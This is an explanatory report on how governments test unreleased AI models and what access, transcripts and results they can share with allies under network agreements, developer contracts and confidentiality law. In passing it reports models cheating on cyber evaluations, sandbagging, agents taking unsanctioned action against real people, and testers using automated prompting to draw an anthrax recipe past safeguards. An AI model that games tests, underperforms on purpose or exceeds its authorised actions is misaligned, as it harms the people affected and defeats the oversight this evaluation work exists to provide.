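# Sharing confidential AI model access and test results among governments

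## What do governments learn from testing an unreleased AI model?

A few governments test advanced AI models before their developers release them. Their testers find out whether a model can break into a computer network or explain how to make a biological weapon, and how much effort it takes to get past its safety rules. Much of what they learn never becomes public. Other governments have an interest in the findings because a new model usually reaches most of the world at once, but the developer and the government that hold them often have good reasons to keep them confidential. Contracts, secrecy laws, export controls and diplomatic caution all affect what one government may share with another.

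An AI institute here means a government body that tests advanced AI models, whatever its official name. Britain announced the first in November 2023. It is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and has more than 100 technical staff. The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) spells the acronym with a second S, which may reflect a change of name. AISI is the larger of the two. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, gives government funding as £360 million for AISI and about $10 million for CAISI this year, though the two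 figures may not cover the same period.

### Who has early access

Neither institute can order a company to hand over a model. CAISI works through agreements with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models. A White House order asks companies to show the government powerful models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework for doing so is voluntary, and the White House had not published it as of September 2026, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

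AISI's access is less secure because most of the models it wants to test belong to foreign companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that it has no legal power to compel access and relies on developers' goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and access resumed after 17 days. The European Commission's AI Office is in a stronger position because the EU's AI Act gives it legal powers over developers.

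Most other governments see a new American model when the public does. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have all formed institutes of some kind. But when Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected organisations in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, The Star reports. Companies sometimes brief allied governments about a model. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) describes one such briefing, for US agencies and their partners in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In a briefing, governments learn only what the company chooses to tell them, which is much less than they could learn from testing the model.

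### Forms of access

Model access is the ability to use or inspect a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides it into three levels. With black-box access, the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the numbers inside the model, and white-box access covers the whole model, including the means to retrain it. For sharing among governments, it is more useful to rank the forms of access by how much damage a leak would do.

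Remote questions come lowest. The model stays on the developer's servers, and testers send it prompts and read the answers. They can discover dangerous abilities this way, but a clean result proves little, because nobody can try every possible prompt. Some risk remains even here. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, warn that anyone who can send enough questions can use the answers to train an imitation of the model, a practice known as distillation. (They wrote about private testers, not governments, and Google supported the work.)

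A version without safeguards is more sensitive. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and often add separate filters. These safeguards hinder testing because a model that refuses to plan an attack may still be able to do it. Testers can find out by using a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training to refuse. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST, and OpenAI gave AISI helpful-only variants for tests of biological misuse. Anyone who stole the login to such a model would have an expert assistant that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Accidents can also happen when authorised testers use the models. AISI runs cyber tests with some filters off and access to the open internet, and its *Incident Report* describes a routine test in which AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

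Testers may also see the model's reasoning. Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and developers often keep the full text from customers. OpenAI has shown it to several outside testers so that they could look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. It also let AISI read the reasoning of its internal safety monitors, the models that check for misuse. A competitor could use the tested model's reasoning for distillation. The monitors' reasoning would be more useful to an attacker, because it shows what they detect and what they let through.

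Internal documents reveal more because they explain the design. OpenAI gave the British government internal policy guidance and unreleased prototypes of safeguards, according to the security news site CyberScoop. Charnock and colleagues would also give testers the composition of the training data and the developer's own test results, so they can check the company's claims. The same documents would save a competitor months of work. Governments do not get all of this information. AISI's researchers receive none about how the leading models are trained, according to The Star.

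The most sensitive material is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model, remove its safeguards and make unlimited copies, which no one can recall. Hurel and colleagues cite LLaMA, which Meta sent to approved outside researchers in February 2023 and whose weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Testers can study a model's internals without holding a copy by using an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers.

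Short testing periods limit what governments learn as much as shallow access does. The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they think testers with one to three weeks can often find only the obvious weaknesses. The developer may also change the model after testing ends, so the findings may describe a version that the public never uses.

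### What there is to share

A test produces several kinds of material, and a government that wants to share its findings with an ally has to choose which to pass on. A leak would harm different parties depending on the material.

| What a government could share | What it consists of | Who a leak would harm |
|---|---|---|
| Access itself | A login, or in the extreme case a copy of the weights, with which another government runs its own tests | The developer, through theft or imitation; the public too, if the version lacks safeguards |
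| Raw transcripts | The full record of prompts, answers and actions | The public, if the record contains working instructions; the developer; the testers, whose methods it reveals |
| Scores | Results such as the number of steps of an attack that the model completed | The developer, whose competitors learn the model's strength before launch |
| Test questions | The tasks, answer keys and simulated networks | The institute that built them, since a model trained on them would score well without having the ability |
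| Methods for drawing out dangerous abilities | The prompts, tools and settings that get the most out of a model | The public, and every developer whose models yield to the same method |
| Vulnerabilities found | Particular ways around a safeguard, or flaws in the surrounding software | The developer and its customers, until the developer fixes them |
| A one-line risk judgement | "This model can attack a company network without help" | Mostly the developer's reputation, and the testing government's standing with that developer |

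Test transcripts can be dangerous. The New York Times reporter watched AISI's testers bombard a chatbot with thousands of automated prompts until it produced a list of materials and a recipe for anthrax, and the newspaper agreed not to name the system. A log of that session would contain instructions for making a weapon and show how to get more of them. A vulnerability stops being dangerous once someone repairs it. CyberScoop describes how researchers combined several software flaws with a known trick for hijacking AI agents and could take over another user's agent half the time. That finding is very useful to a criminal or a spy before the repair, but afterwards it mainly helps other testers look for the same weakness elsewhere.

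Test scores are short and contain no instructions, so they seem natural to exchange, but they are easy to misread. AISI has shown that a model's measured ability changes with the amount of computing power testers let it use, and in July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A foreign official who receives only a score cannot tell whether the model cheated or whether it would have scored higher with more computing power. To judge that, the official needs the test method and probably some transcripts, which are riskier to send. A one-line judgement reveals the least, but it gives the recipient nothing to check.

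The need to keep test results secret is a matter of degree. Hurel and colleagues rate evaluation data and results among the least risky things overall for an outside tester to hold, well below the ability to alter a model's internals. Yet they rate the risk from accidental exposure as "high", because it reveals sensitive findings and methods. Their ratings are indicative and rest partly on expert workshops, but the pattern fits the table. A leaked result will not let anyone rebuild the model, but it may show them the model's weaknesses.

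### Why governments want to pool findings, and why they hesitate

One reason to pool test results is that they usually stay in one country even though the model is released in many. If a model can help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, it can do so in Nairobi as well as in London, and AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. Few governments could find these vulnerabilities themselves, because skilled testers are scarce and expensive. AISI pays most staff no more than £145,000 a year and competes for them with companies that offer millions. Repeated testing also burdens developers. Charnock and colleagues describe the staff time needed to supervise outside testers and secure their access, and the risk that a longer test delays a release. A company that accepts testing by two governments may be reluctant to accept it from ten, especially if they all ask much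 the same questions in the same fortnight.

Some governments already pool their testing work. In April 2024, Britain and the United States agreed to test models jointly and to share research and model access. Their institutes then jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In May 2026, AISI and its Australian counterpart made a more limited agreement to share research findings.

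The reluctance exists partly because the testing is voluntary. Companies have no legal duty to cooperate, so if a company's secret leaks, it may offer the institute less next time, even if the leak came from another government with which the institute had shared the secret. Each new recipient adds people, passwords and computers that the first government does not control. Testers who work on several companies' models also carry knowledge from one to the next without meaning to. Charnock and colleagues raise this worry about private evaluators, and it also applies to governments with national champions of their own.

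Governments also test models for national security reasons. AISI works with Britain's security agencies, and CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified settings. Learning how a model can attack networks helps a government defend its own networks and perhaps attack others, and it may prefer to fix its vulnerabilities before sharing what it found. The Star reports that AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

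### An example case

Suppose that ten days before an American developer releases a new model, testers at AISI find that it can complete a simulated attack on a company network from beginning to end. This is plausible, since AISI reported in the spring of 2026 that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would need about 20 hours.

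The testers now have a score, a set of transcripts, the simulated network and the settings that brought out the ability. They must decide what to tell Canada, Japan, the European Commission and Kenya, all partners of Britain in the international network of AI institutes. Canada is also in the Five Eyes, so it has long experience handling British secrets. Japan is a close partner outside that alliance, and its institute could try to repeat the result. The Commission is a regulator and might have to act on what it hears. Kenya's banks and ministries will be exposed to the new model on the same day as everyone else's.

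A one-sentence warning might be enough for all four to put their network defenders on alert, but none of them could verify it. The transcripts would let Japan's testers judge the finding for themselves, but would also show anyone who intercepted them how to stage the attack. If Britain says nothing, it keeps the developer's information confidential, but the other four learn of the danger only after the release, if at all.

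## What does the international network of AI institutes share?

Members of the international network of AI institutes, which include Britain, Canada, Japan, Kenya and the European Commission, have exchanged test questions, code, transcripts and advice on method, almost all of it about models that anyone could already use. Nothing they have published shows one member giving the others its findings on a model before release, although the network seems an obvious place to pass on a warning about an unreleased model. Members may still share such findings in private, and a confidential exchange would leave few traces.

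### The founding texts

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to build the network. The text they signed, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), says their cooperation "may include" sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks "as appropriate". In its press release that day, the UK government announced that cooperation "will include" sharing such information, which the signatories had not promised.

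The institutes launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with a short *Mission Statement* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). It has four priorities: research, testing, guidance on interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at every stage of development. The testing priority is the most important for information sharing, because that work "may include conducting joint testing exercises and sharing results from domestic evaluations, as appropriate".

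A domestic evaluation is a test that a member runs at home, and the wording doesn't exclude tests of unreleased models. AISI could therefore send its finding in the example case to every other member within the network's mission. But "may" makes sharing optional, and "as appropriate" lets each member decide when to share. The rest of the text describes only what members "plan" and "intend" to do.

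A careful sender would also want a promise of confidentiality, a secure channel and a limit on onward sharing, where a recipient passes information it received in confidence to a third party. The mission statement provides none of these. If AISI sent Kenya a transcript, the mission statement would not stop Kenya from giving it to another country, although a separate agreement or Kenyan law might.

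In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) urged members to agree at their San Francisco meeting on how to share information, and suggested secure protocols and perhaps later a clearing house. They saw the network more as a gathering of separate bodies than as a body in its own right. The main documents that members have published since then, up to July 2026, establish no duty to share information, confidentiality agreement or secure channel. Some pairs of members have their own arrangements. The Australian Government has a memorandum with Canada on exchanging information about AI risks, methods, tools and evaluations, and Britain and the United States have tested unreleased models together.

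### Three joint exercises

Members have run three joint testing exercises, mostly on models whose weights anyone could download.

| Exercise | Models tested | Status when tested | What members exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Public weights | Code, output logs, transcripts |
| Languages, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Public weights | Translated prompts, the models' answers, human ratings |
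| AI agents, findings published July 2025 | Six unnamed models, A to F, two of them only as judges | Four with public weights; A and C closed | Tasks, simulated tools, transcripts, human ratings |

The pilot shows how much members can exchange when nothing is secret. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama on the same three public benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Their scores in school arithmetic differed by more than five percentage points. They exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to the way each team had limited and processed the model's answers. If Llama had been an unreleased model, all three governments would have learned a good deal about it from those logs.

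The languages exercise had more participants but exposed less about each model. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how members translated more than 6,000 prompts to see whether safety rules that hold in English also hold in languages such as Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Singapore ran the tests and sent the answers to the other institutes, which judged them in their own languages. The institutes then put the prompts online and named both models, but did not reveal which results belonged to which model. Perhaps they did not want to embarrass a developer, even though anyone could download and test the models.

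In the agents exercise, members tested AI systems that use tools and carry out tasks on their own. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identifies the models only by letter. Model A behaved safely in at most about 57% of tasks in any language, and Model B in about 35%. An official outside the exercise cannot act on those figures without knowing which products the models are.

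Britain led the cyberattack part of this exercise. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two models through public sets of hacking tasks, and Australia, Canada, Kenya, South Korea and the AI Office analysed the transcripts. Three of the four partners in the example case have therefore already studied records of AI agents attempting to hack systems, and know how to handle this kind of material. But a transcript that concerns a company's unreleased product and may contain a working attack would be new to them.

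No public account of the three exercises mentions an unreleased model. The only doubt is about Models A and C, whose developers keep the weights private. Most companies also keep the weights of their commercial models private, so a closed model may still be publicly available. Singapore and South Korea both tested Model A, which would be simple with a commercial product but would require special permission with an unreleased one. Model A was therefore probably on sale, but this too is an inference.

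Members have explained some of their choices. Seah and colleagues wanted models of different sizes, some open and some closed. The Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) states that the aim was to improve testing methods, not to rank models. Neither explanation covers why members used only released models, if they did. The likely reason is convenience, since a public model can be tested without the developer's consent, every institute can run it, and a leaked transcript does little harm.

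The United States, home to most of the leading developers, helped to lead the pilot but is the only member not listed as a participant in the other two exercises. It did send a representative to the network's meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the Australian Government.

### After the change of name

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network dropped "Safety Institutes" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes members as having so far exchanged knowledge about evaluation and measurement, and does not mention findings about particular models.

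Two months later, members published what they had agreed in San Diego. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of consensus, all about method. For example, evaluators should decide in advance what they want to learn, and report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work. It also lists five open questions, including what information evaluators should share or withhold. That question concerns evaluators in general, including private ones, rather than governments specifically. Still, members had no common view of what was appropriate to share, fifteen months after promising to share results "as appropriate".

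The institutes also have national aims. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI takes part to promote practices that encourage innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. CAISI also intends to keep advocating for American interests in the network. That is normal for a government agency, but it gives other members no reason to expect to receive confidential American findings.

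The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first full guidance, *Best Practice*, in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. It is for outside evaluators who run automatically graded tests, and recommends that they try out their prompts on different questions from those they use for the final score, keep complete logs, and check whether the model has cheated. The guidance does not cover the interpretation of results, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or studies of whether a model makes people better at a harmful task. It leaves most of the detail on testing agents to other publications. These areas are the most likely to produce findings that a government would want to keep secret, and AISI's finding in the example case comes from one of them. Members plan to address agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International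 evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Neither the February text nor the July guidance contains results on a named unreleased model. The closest thing to a sharing rule comes from one member, the Canadian institute. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada in July 2026, argues for openness by default but distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough information to understand a result. Developers may need full details of a vulnerability to fix it. Trusted bodies such as governments could, under suitable controls, receive more than the public does.

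The Canadian proposal lists the network's members among those who could receive methods for breaking safeguards, provided that the sender transmits them securely. Question sets about weapons or cyberattacks could go to vetted recipients who need them. This would allow more sharing than the members have agreed to together, but the proposal does not specify who would vet recipients or what channel to use.

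### Thurnherr's three tiers

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025), by a researcher outside the network, is the most detailed public attempt to say what "as appropriate" should mean. It examines what the British and American institutes would gain or lose by sharing with the other members. Sharing would give them partners able to take on part of the work and a reputation for taking their responsibilities seriously. Common standards would also spare developers from conflicting demands and make it harder for them to move to the country with the weakest rules. However, sharing risks leaks and the loss of companies' cooperation. Even a test result alone could help a rival by showing which line of research is worth pursuing.

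Thurnherr then puts two questions to any piece of information that would be useful to share:

1. Could it include sensitive or proprietary material?
2. If it leaked, could it help someone build more capable AI or increase risks to national security?

If both answers are no, the institute should share the information by default. If either is yes, it should keep the information from the network for now, though it might still tell a trusted ally. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, the institute should decide case by case according to its own country's priorities.

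The information that passes both tests, which Thurnherr calls "No Brainers", is mostly about how institutes do their work. It includes lessons from setting up an institute, research plans, standards for testing models and estimating risks, and testing software such as AISI's Inspect. It also includes definitions of an AI incident, because countries will need shared definitions if they ever build an international reporting system.

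The "Gray Area" contains unfinished safety research, forecasts of what future models will be able to do, detailed testing methods, and test results that an institute shares after a model's release. All would help other institutes, but each carries some risk. Unfinished research may contain ideas for making models more capable, and a forecast that a model will be useful for a particular crime might encourage someone to steal the model. Whether a developer objects to sharing test results depends largely on how detailed they are, since it may accept a summary but not a full report.

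"High Trust" information should stay out of the network unless conditions change. Thurnherr includes in this category reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, access to unreleased models, test results shared before release, and proprietary information such as weights, training data and development know-how. Other governments would want incident reports so they could prepare for the misuse of a stolen model, but a detailed report would also show thieves where the company's defences are weak.

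Thurnherr presents all this as provisional. The categories are broad, and some contain both harmless and dangerous material. The balance would also change if institutes gained legal powers over developers and so depended less on their goodwill.

### The tiers in practice

In the example case, AISI's finding is a test result from ten days before the model's release, so it is High Trust information and the international network should not receive it. Britain might tell Canada or Japan separately. On the day of release, the finding moves into the Gray Area, and Britain can consider telling all members of the network. The settings that brought out the ability, and probably the simulated network used in the test, count as detailed testing methods and are in the Gray Area both before and after release.

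This protects the developer well but leaves most partners uninformed during the ten days when a warning would be most useful. The framework weighs benefits to Britain and the United States, so the safety of a Kenyan bank matters mainly for the goodwill that Britain and the United States would earn by helping it. The framework also doesn't treat a one-sentence warning as a separate case. Such a warning threatens little beyond reputations, so the answer to Thurnherr's first question is arguably unclear and the answer to the second is close to no. Britain could then decide case by case. Thurnherr accepts that less detailed versions of sensitive reports may be fit to share, so the framework could probably accommodate a short warning.

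Events since 2025 mostly fit the tiers. The network's joint guidance and shared testing software belong in the No Brainer tier. Results on unreleased models have come out later and through other channels. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before release. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reported the finding the following year, when it was safe to discuss and other governments could only learn from the method.

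Anthropic's Mythos is harder to place in Thurnherr's tiers, which assume that a model has a single release date, because it went at first only to selected organisations. AISI's finding that Mythos could exploit security weaknesses became public in the same month, April 2026. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), the British technology secretary told reporters that many countries then wanted to learn from AISI's work. Publication informed the network's members, as the network itself might have done, and it reached non-members such as Germany at the same time.

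Thurnherr's framework is also out of date in one respect. The White House interrupted AISI's access in September 2026, so before sharing a finding, Britain now has to consider whether the US government would object. Neither of Thurnherr's questions covers this. Thurnherr treats Britain and the United States as similarly well placed and worries mainly about offending companies.

### The case for sharing more

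Adan and colleagues think that institutes should share at least some test results with one another. Only a few have access to unreleased models, but they could keep the rest well informed by sharing what they find. This would also save institutes from repeating each other's work. CSIS, another Washington think tank, similarly argues in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) that ten members who pool their expertise and divide up the research achieve more than agreements between pairs of countries.

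The argument about cost is convincing for methods, which members already share, but weaker for results on unreleased models, where the main obstacle is the risk of a leak or of losing a developer's cooperation. Adan and colleagues acknowledge both problems and propose building secure channels like those that national financial intelligence units use among themselves. Such channels would make the case for telling all four partners before release much stronger.

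Even these advocates suggest that methods for testing national security risks might go only to institutes whose governments already share intelligence and have secure systems. Under that rule, Canada could receive the settings that AISI used in the example case, but Kenya probably could not. Britain would have to decide whether to share them with Japan and the Commission.

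## What do developers allow a government to pass on?

Britain may not be free to decide alone whether to share AISI's findings with other governments. AISI sees unreleased models by agreement with their developers, and the terms may limit whom it can tell. Most of those terms are secret. The British and American governments have described their arrangements with developers, and Britain has published three short memoranda, but nothing they have made public contains a rule on passing findings to another country. Any such rule must come from unpublished contracts or from the general law on trade secrets and confidence.

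### The American agreements

CAISI's first testing agreements were with Anthropic and OpenAI and date from August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. They were memoranda of understanding, which are written statements of what the parties intend to do. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says they set out how the institute would receive major new models before and after release. Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) reported that the institute also planned from the start to work with its British counterpart on recommendations to the two companies.

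By May 2026, CAISI had renegotiated both agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) confirmed that the two partnerships now operate under updated memoranda. NIST has announced these agreements and the newer ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but has apparently not published any of their texts.

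NIST explains that evaluators from across the US government can join the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies. The Department of Energy (2024) also has a memorandum with the Commerce Department under which NIST can exchange information with the national laboratories, including those that work on nuclear weapons. A developer that lets CAISI test its model should therefore expect several US agencies to learn the results, but NIST does not mention foreign recipients.

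CAISI has nevertheless evaluated OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in partnership with AISI, according to NIST. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* explains that both companies supplied non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Each company worked with both institutes and wrote publicly about it, so each had almost certainly agreed to some exchange between the institutes. That agreement wouldn't necessarily have allowed either institute to bring in a third government.

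### The British memoranda

AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), signed memoranda with three developers in 2025. The memoranda deal mostly with economic growth and public services. The only passage about AISI in the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) commits the two sides to continue their research on models' capabilities and security risks. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) raises the possibility of a "new technical information sharing programme" with AISI and of spreading knowledge about risks "across government", which presumably means the British government.

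The December agreement with Google goes furthest. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), AISI gets "priority technical access" to the company's most advanced models, and the two sides exchange technical information about emerging risks. The memorandum lasts 36 months. Its only rules on handling information concern privacy. Both sides must follow data protection law and make a separate agreement before they process personal data.

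None of the three memoranda defines confidential information or mentions passing anything to another government. All are voluntary and not legally binding. Each is "without prejudice" to binding agreements, so it leaves any such agreements in force. That is a standard legal phrase, but it would be consistent with AISI having separate testing contracts with the companies. A rule on onward sharing would naturally belong in any such contracts.

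Google DeepMind has a second memorandum with AISI, on research. In the company's announcement, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) write that it covers access to proprietary models, data and ideas, as well as joint publications. The announcement does not include the memorandum's text.

On its website, AISI lists "sharing findings with allies" as part of its work, but does not specify which findings or which allies. Either developers have given it some permission to share findings, or it shares only those that need no permission.

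Another government can avoid the problem by dealing with the developer directly. The Australian Government (2026) signed a memorandum with Anthropic in April that provides for technical exchanges with Australia's own AI institute about emerging capabilities and risks. The memorandum has no legal effect, but it could let Australia hear about a danger from Anthropic without AISI having to ask permission to pass it on. The developer still chooses which governments to deal with, and a country with a small market has less to offer it.

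### The clauses that matter

The closest published document to the secret testing contracts is NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement*, a template that developers sign to enter their chatbots in ARIA, a NIST research programme on the risks and effects of AI. The test scenarios, such as "TV Spoilers" and "Meal Planner", are low-stakes. A developer would probably insist on stricter terms for an unreleased model, but the template covers most of the points such a contract would have to settle.

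The ARIA agreement treats the developer's connecting software and login details as proprietary, but not the chatbot's answers. NIST may disclose those answers, once anonymised, together with the conversation logs and the assessors' scores. The developer of an unreleased model would want the definition of confidential material to cover answers and scores too, and perhaps the fact that a test is taking place. This definition matters more than any other clause because even a strict consent rule has no effect on material outside it.

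**Permitted purpose.** NIST may use the proprietary material only for the research project, not for oversight or certification. If an early-access contract limited AISI to "evaluating the model", AISI would find it hard to justify warning Japan. A warning would be much easier to justify if the contract's stated purpose were to protect the public from dangerous models.

**Permitted recipients.** NIST may redistribute the proprietary material only as the agreement authorises. It may use contractors, but remains responsible for meeting its obligations. An early-access contract could treat allied institutes like contractors, naming them as recipients and making the institute that shares the material responsible for their mistakes. AISI might then hesitate to share, since it cannot supervise another government's staff.

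**Consent and review.** A consent clause lets the developer veto disclosure. A review clause only lets it see a draft and object to including trade secrets. The ARIA agreement has neither clause for test results, and NIST may publish them at its discretion and share them with other developers in the programme. A review period can stop an urgent warning from arriving in time. In the example case, AISI has ten days, so a two-week review would end after the model's release.

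**Return or destruction.** NIST must delete the proprietary material within 60 days of the project's end, but it may keep one secure copy to prove compliance. A developer can withdraw on 30 days' notice, but NIST can keep using the answers it has already collected. It is harder to meet a duty to delete a file once other governments have it. Before sending a transcript to Canada, AISI would need Canada to promise to delete it on the same terms.

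**Exceptions.** Confidentiality agreements commonly allow disclosures that the law requires, for example under a court order. The ARIA agreement also preserves the right of government employees to report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to an inspector general. These exceptions wouldn't help AISI warn a foreign government unless a law or treaty required the warning, and the network's founding texts don't require one. To allow warnings in an emergency, the parties would have to write an exception into the contract and agree on who decides what counts as an emergency. The ARIA agreement has no such exception.

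### The law behind the contract

Officials also have legal duties that do not depend on the contract. In the United States, the main one comes from the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905), which makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose certain business information "to any extent not authorized by law". The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and the employee must also lose their job. An unauthorized disclosure can therefore lead to criminal punishment for the official as well as strain the agency's relationship with the company.

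The Act covers more than trade secrets in the usual sense. It also covers information about a company's "processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus", whether the company provides it or officials learn it through an examination or investigation. A CAISI employee could not safely assume that a test result may be shared just because CAISI produced it. The legality of sharing it depends largely on whether another law authorises the disclosure, and the Act contains no general exception for allied governments.

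Cooperative research and development agreements, known as CRADAs, have a further layer of protection. These are agreements in which a federal laboratory and an outside partner both contribute staff, equipment or other resources to a research project, though the laboratory may not give the partner money. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 3710a* treats two kinds of information differently:

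- The laboratory may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from the partner.
- The laboratory may protect sensitive results of the joint research for up to five years, and this can include exempting them from freedom-of-information requests. An agency can extend the protection to 30 years in special cases, such as nuclear technology that takes a long time to reach the market.

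If this law applied to CAISI's testing, CAISI would have to keep a developer's description of its safeguards secret, but would have some discretion over its own test results. People outside the agreements can't be sure that it applies. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* uses the term "CRADA" for an agreement with a non-profit software developer, whereas NIST calls its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda. Those memoranda may still be CRADAs, because the legal definition depends on what the parties contribute. But NIST can also test AI systems under other powers, as it does in ARIA.

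In Britain, the comparable protection is the duty of confidence, which judges developed through case law. It can arise without a contract, from the circumstances in which someone hands over information. AISI is therefore not free to pass on what a developer has told it in private just because their memorandum is not legally binding. A claim traditionally requires that the information was confidential in nature, that the recipient received it in circumstances that implied a duty of confidence, and that the recipient used it without permission and to the provider's detriment.

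A 2026 Upper Tribunal ruling, *UKRI v (1) ICO and (2) Kirkham*, clarified whose view of confidentiality counts. A member of the public had asked a research funding body for material that universities had submitted about their doctoral training centres. A lower tribunal ordered disclosure, partly because of how the funding body regarded the material. The Upper Tribunal held that the lower tribunal should instead have asked whether the universities expected the material to stay confidential and whether its confidentiality was of substantial concern to them. By the same reasoning, the developer's expectations would count for more than AISI's opinion of how sensitive the information is.

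*Section 41*, guidance from Britain's information regulator, the ICO, explains that a developer cannot make information confidential just by calling it so. There is also a public interest defence, but in a case about disclosure to the public, the Upper Tribunal held that the public interest must be "exceptional" to defeat an otherwise valid claim. A private warning to another government's network defenders would reveal less and might be easier to defend, though this remains untested.

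The duty is less clear for findings that AISI produces itself. If AISI discovers that a model can attack a network, the developer did not give it that information. But AISI could make the discovery only because it had private access, and the developer could argue that AISI used that access for a purpose the developer never agreed to. A well-drafted contract would settle the point.

### The price of losing trust

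The developer has the stronger position in negotiating such a contract because AISI cannot compel it to provide access. The developer benefits from having AISI's experts search for weaknesses in its product, but it gains little when AISI shares the results with Kenya, and every additional recipient increases the risk of a leak. The developer will therefore tend to ask for a narrow sharing clause, and AISI has little to offer in exchange for a wider one.

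A developer that no longer trusts an institute can make the relationship less useful without ending it. Thurnherr points out that an institute may not know what information to ask for. The developer could answer every question and still leave out an internal test that the institute has never heard of. Similarly, Hurel and colleagues found that developers already restrict private evaluators' access because of security concerns, which leaves the evaluators without information they need to do their work well.

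There seems to be no public case of a developer cutting off an institute for telling an ally too much. The danger is plausible mainly because developers can withdraw access so easily. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. This was reportedly the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch, and comparable American organisations did receive it. Anthropic gave no public reason, but British officials reportedly saw the move as falling into line with the Trump administration.

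The British government did not criticise Anthropic. A spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* stressed that AISI still worked closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model the week before.

Critics think voluntary testing gives companies too much control. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote after the Mythos 5.1 episode that an institute which depends on volunteers "has no teeth", and called for mandatory independent testing. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, makes the broader complaint that people outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington have little say when access to advanced AI becomes a security matter. In the United States, organisations from both left and right have also written to the White House asking it to publish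 its AI security framework, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

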